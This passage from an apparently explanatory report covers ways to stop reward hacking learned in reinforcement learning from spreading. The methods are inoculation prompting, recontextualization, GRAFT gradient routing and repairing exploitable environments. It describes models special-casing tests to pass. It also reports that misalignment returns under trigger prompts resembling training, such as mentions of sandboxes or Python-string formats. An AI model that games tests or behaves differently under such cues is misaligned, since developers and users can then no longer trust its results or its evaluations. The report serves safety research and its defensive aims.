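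An early checkpoint is also less skilled, as the poorly written early rollouts in Tiwari's experiments showed. A developer who used one would lose some of what the model learned from reinforcement learning.

### Changing the prompt in the training data

Deleting an instruction to hack can increase hacking, so adding one might reduce it. Inoculation prompting applies this idea by putting a request for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt and leaving it out in deployment. A model that sees hacks only after a request to hack can learn to follow the request, so its default behaviour is less likely to change.

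Recontextualization applies such a prompt only when training on the rollouts, not when sampling them. This suits rejection-sampling fine-tuning, where sampling and training are already separate steps. A developer could sample with an ordinary prompt, filter the rollouts, and then add a sentence to the prompt that permits special-casing before SFT. The GPT-4o-mini experiment did the reverse, which its authors also called recontextualization.

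Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that a prompt tends to work better if it brings out the behaviour more strongly in the untrained model, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. Small changes in wording can also matter. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code. Prompts that mentioned "malice" prevented broad misalignment almost completely, while prompts that mentioned being "evil" worked less well.

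When the gradient-routing researchers used inoculation with Qwen3-8B on the Countdown-Code puzzles, it reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

#### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

An inoculated model can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the one used in training. Tan and colleagues found that even the prompt "You write secure code" could bring back misalignment in models inoculated against the effects of insecure code.

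In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with other remedies. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. It gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, as in the code examples. Training on up to 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code did not solve the problem either.

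Given these results, developers who test a re-trained model only with standard questions may miss a tendency to reward hack. If a few hacks got through the filter, the tendency may appear only in prompts that look like the training tasks. Tests should therefore reuse the formats, tool descriptions and system prompts from the training environment.

Dubiński and colleagues also found that inoculation left less conditional misalignment when the model trained on its own outputs, or on data that included reasoning, though neither feature removed the problem completely. Re-training on a policy's own rollouts often has both features, so it may carry less of this risk than training on answers from other sources.

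The triggers can be ordinary words. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports on a model inoculated with prompts built around an invented word. Its misalignment score was 0.21 by default, 0.38 when the prompt mentioned a sandbox and 0.51 when it mentioned quarantine. Coding agents often work in environments called sandboxes, so a deployed agent could encounter such a trigger by accident.

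According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts bring the behaviour back more strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to its state during inoculated training. This similarity was a better predictor than similarity of wording or meaning, so developers cannot reliably find the prompts that trigger the behaviour by looking for similar wording. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

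*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes using the inoculation prompt only on examples that mix wanted and unwanted traits. Clean examples get other prompts, including neutral ones and ones that negate the inoculation prompt. The paper reports that this narrows the range of triggers and preserves more of the wanted behaviour. A filter could supply the labels, and the inoculation prompt could then be used on rollouts that the filter classified with low confidence.

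### Training a part of the model that can be removed

A filter discards the hacks it finds, although they contain information about what the model should not do. GRAFT, a gradient-routing method, uses them in training. It adds two sets of new parameters to the model, one to keep and one to delete after training. Rollouts flagged as hacks update only the second set, and other rollouts update both. Deleting the second set removes much of what the model learned about hacking.

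The researchers tested this on the same coding data as their perfect filter. Half of the rollouts were hacks, but only a fifth of those hacks were labelled. When told to subvert the task, the GRAFT model never hacked, while the model trained on perfectly filtered data hacked about 30% of the time. Both models solved about the same number of tasks honestly. Without that instruction, GRAFT had no clear advantage. The researchers also note that refusing to hack when a user asks for it is not always desirable, since it means ignoring an instruction.

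With GRAFT, useful skills can end up in the parameters that are later deleted. The method also fails if what the model learns from labelled hacks does not carry over to the unlabelled ones.

### Repairing the environment first

Repairing a task so that it has no exploit removes a source of hack-related reasoning as well as the hacks themselves. In the GPT-4o-mini experiment, the exploit existed because one test was wrong. With that test corrected, an honest program would have passed every test, and nothing in the task would have prompted reasoning about special-casing. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, preventing hacking was also one of three measures that worked against wider misalignment in MacDiarmid's experiments.

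Removing exploits from the environment may not prevent every unwanted change. Golechha and colleagues trained comparison models in the same environment with the exploits disabled, and one, Olmo-7B, still drifted slightly toward misalignment. Developers also have to find the exploits first, and both models in Yudelson and Ivanov's study found a universal hack in an environment designed not to have one.

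To keep the policy from learning to hack, developers have to repair the environment before reinforcement learning begins. If they repair it only before sampling, no new hacks will enter the data, but the policy generating the rollouts will already have learned to hack, and its data may still pass on that tendency. Dang's destructive teacher generated its data on safe tasks that never called for deleting anything, and its students still became more destructive.
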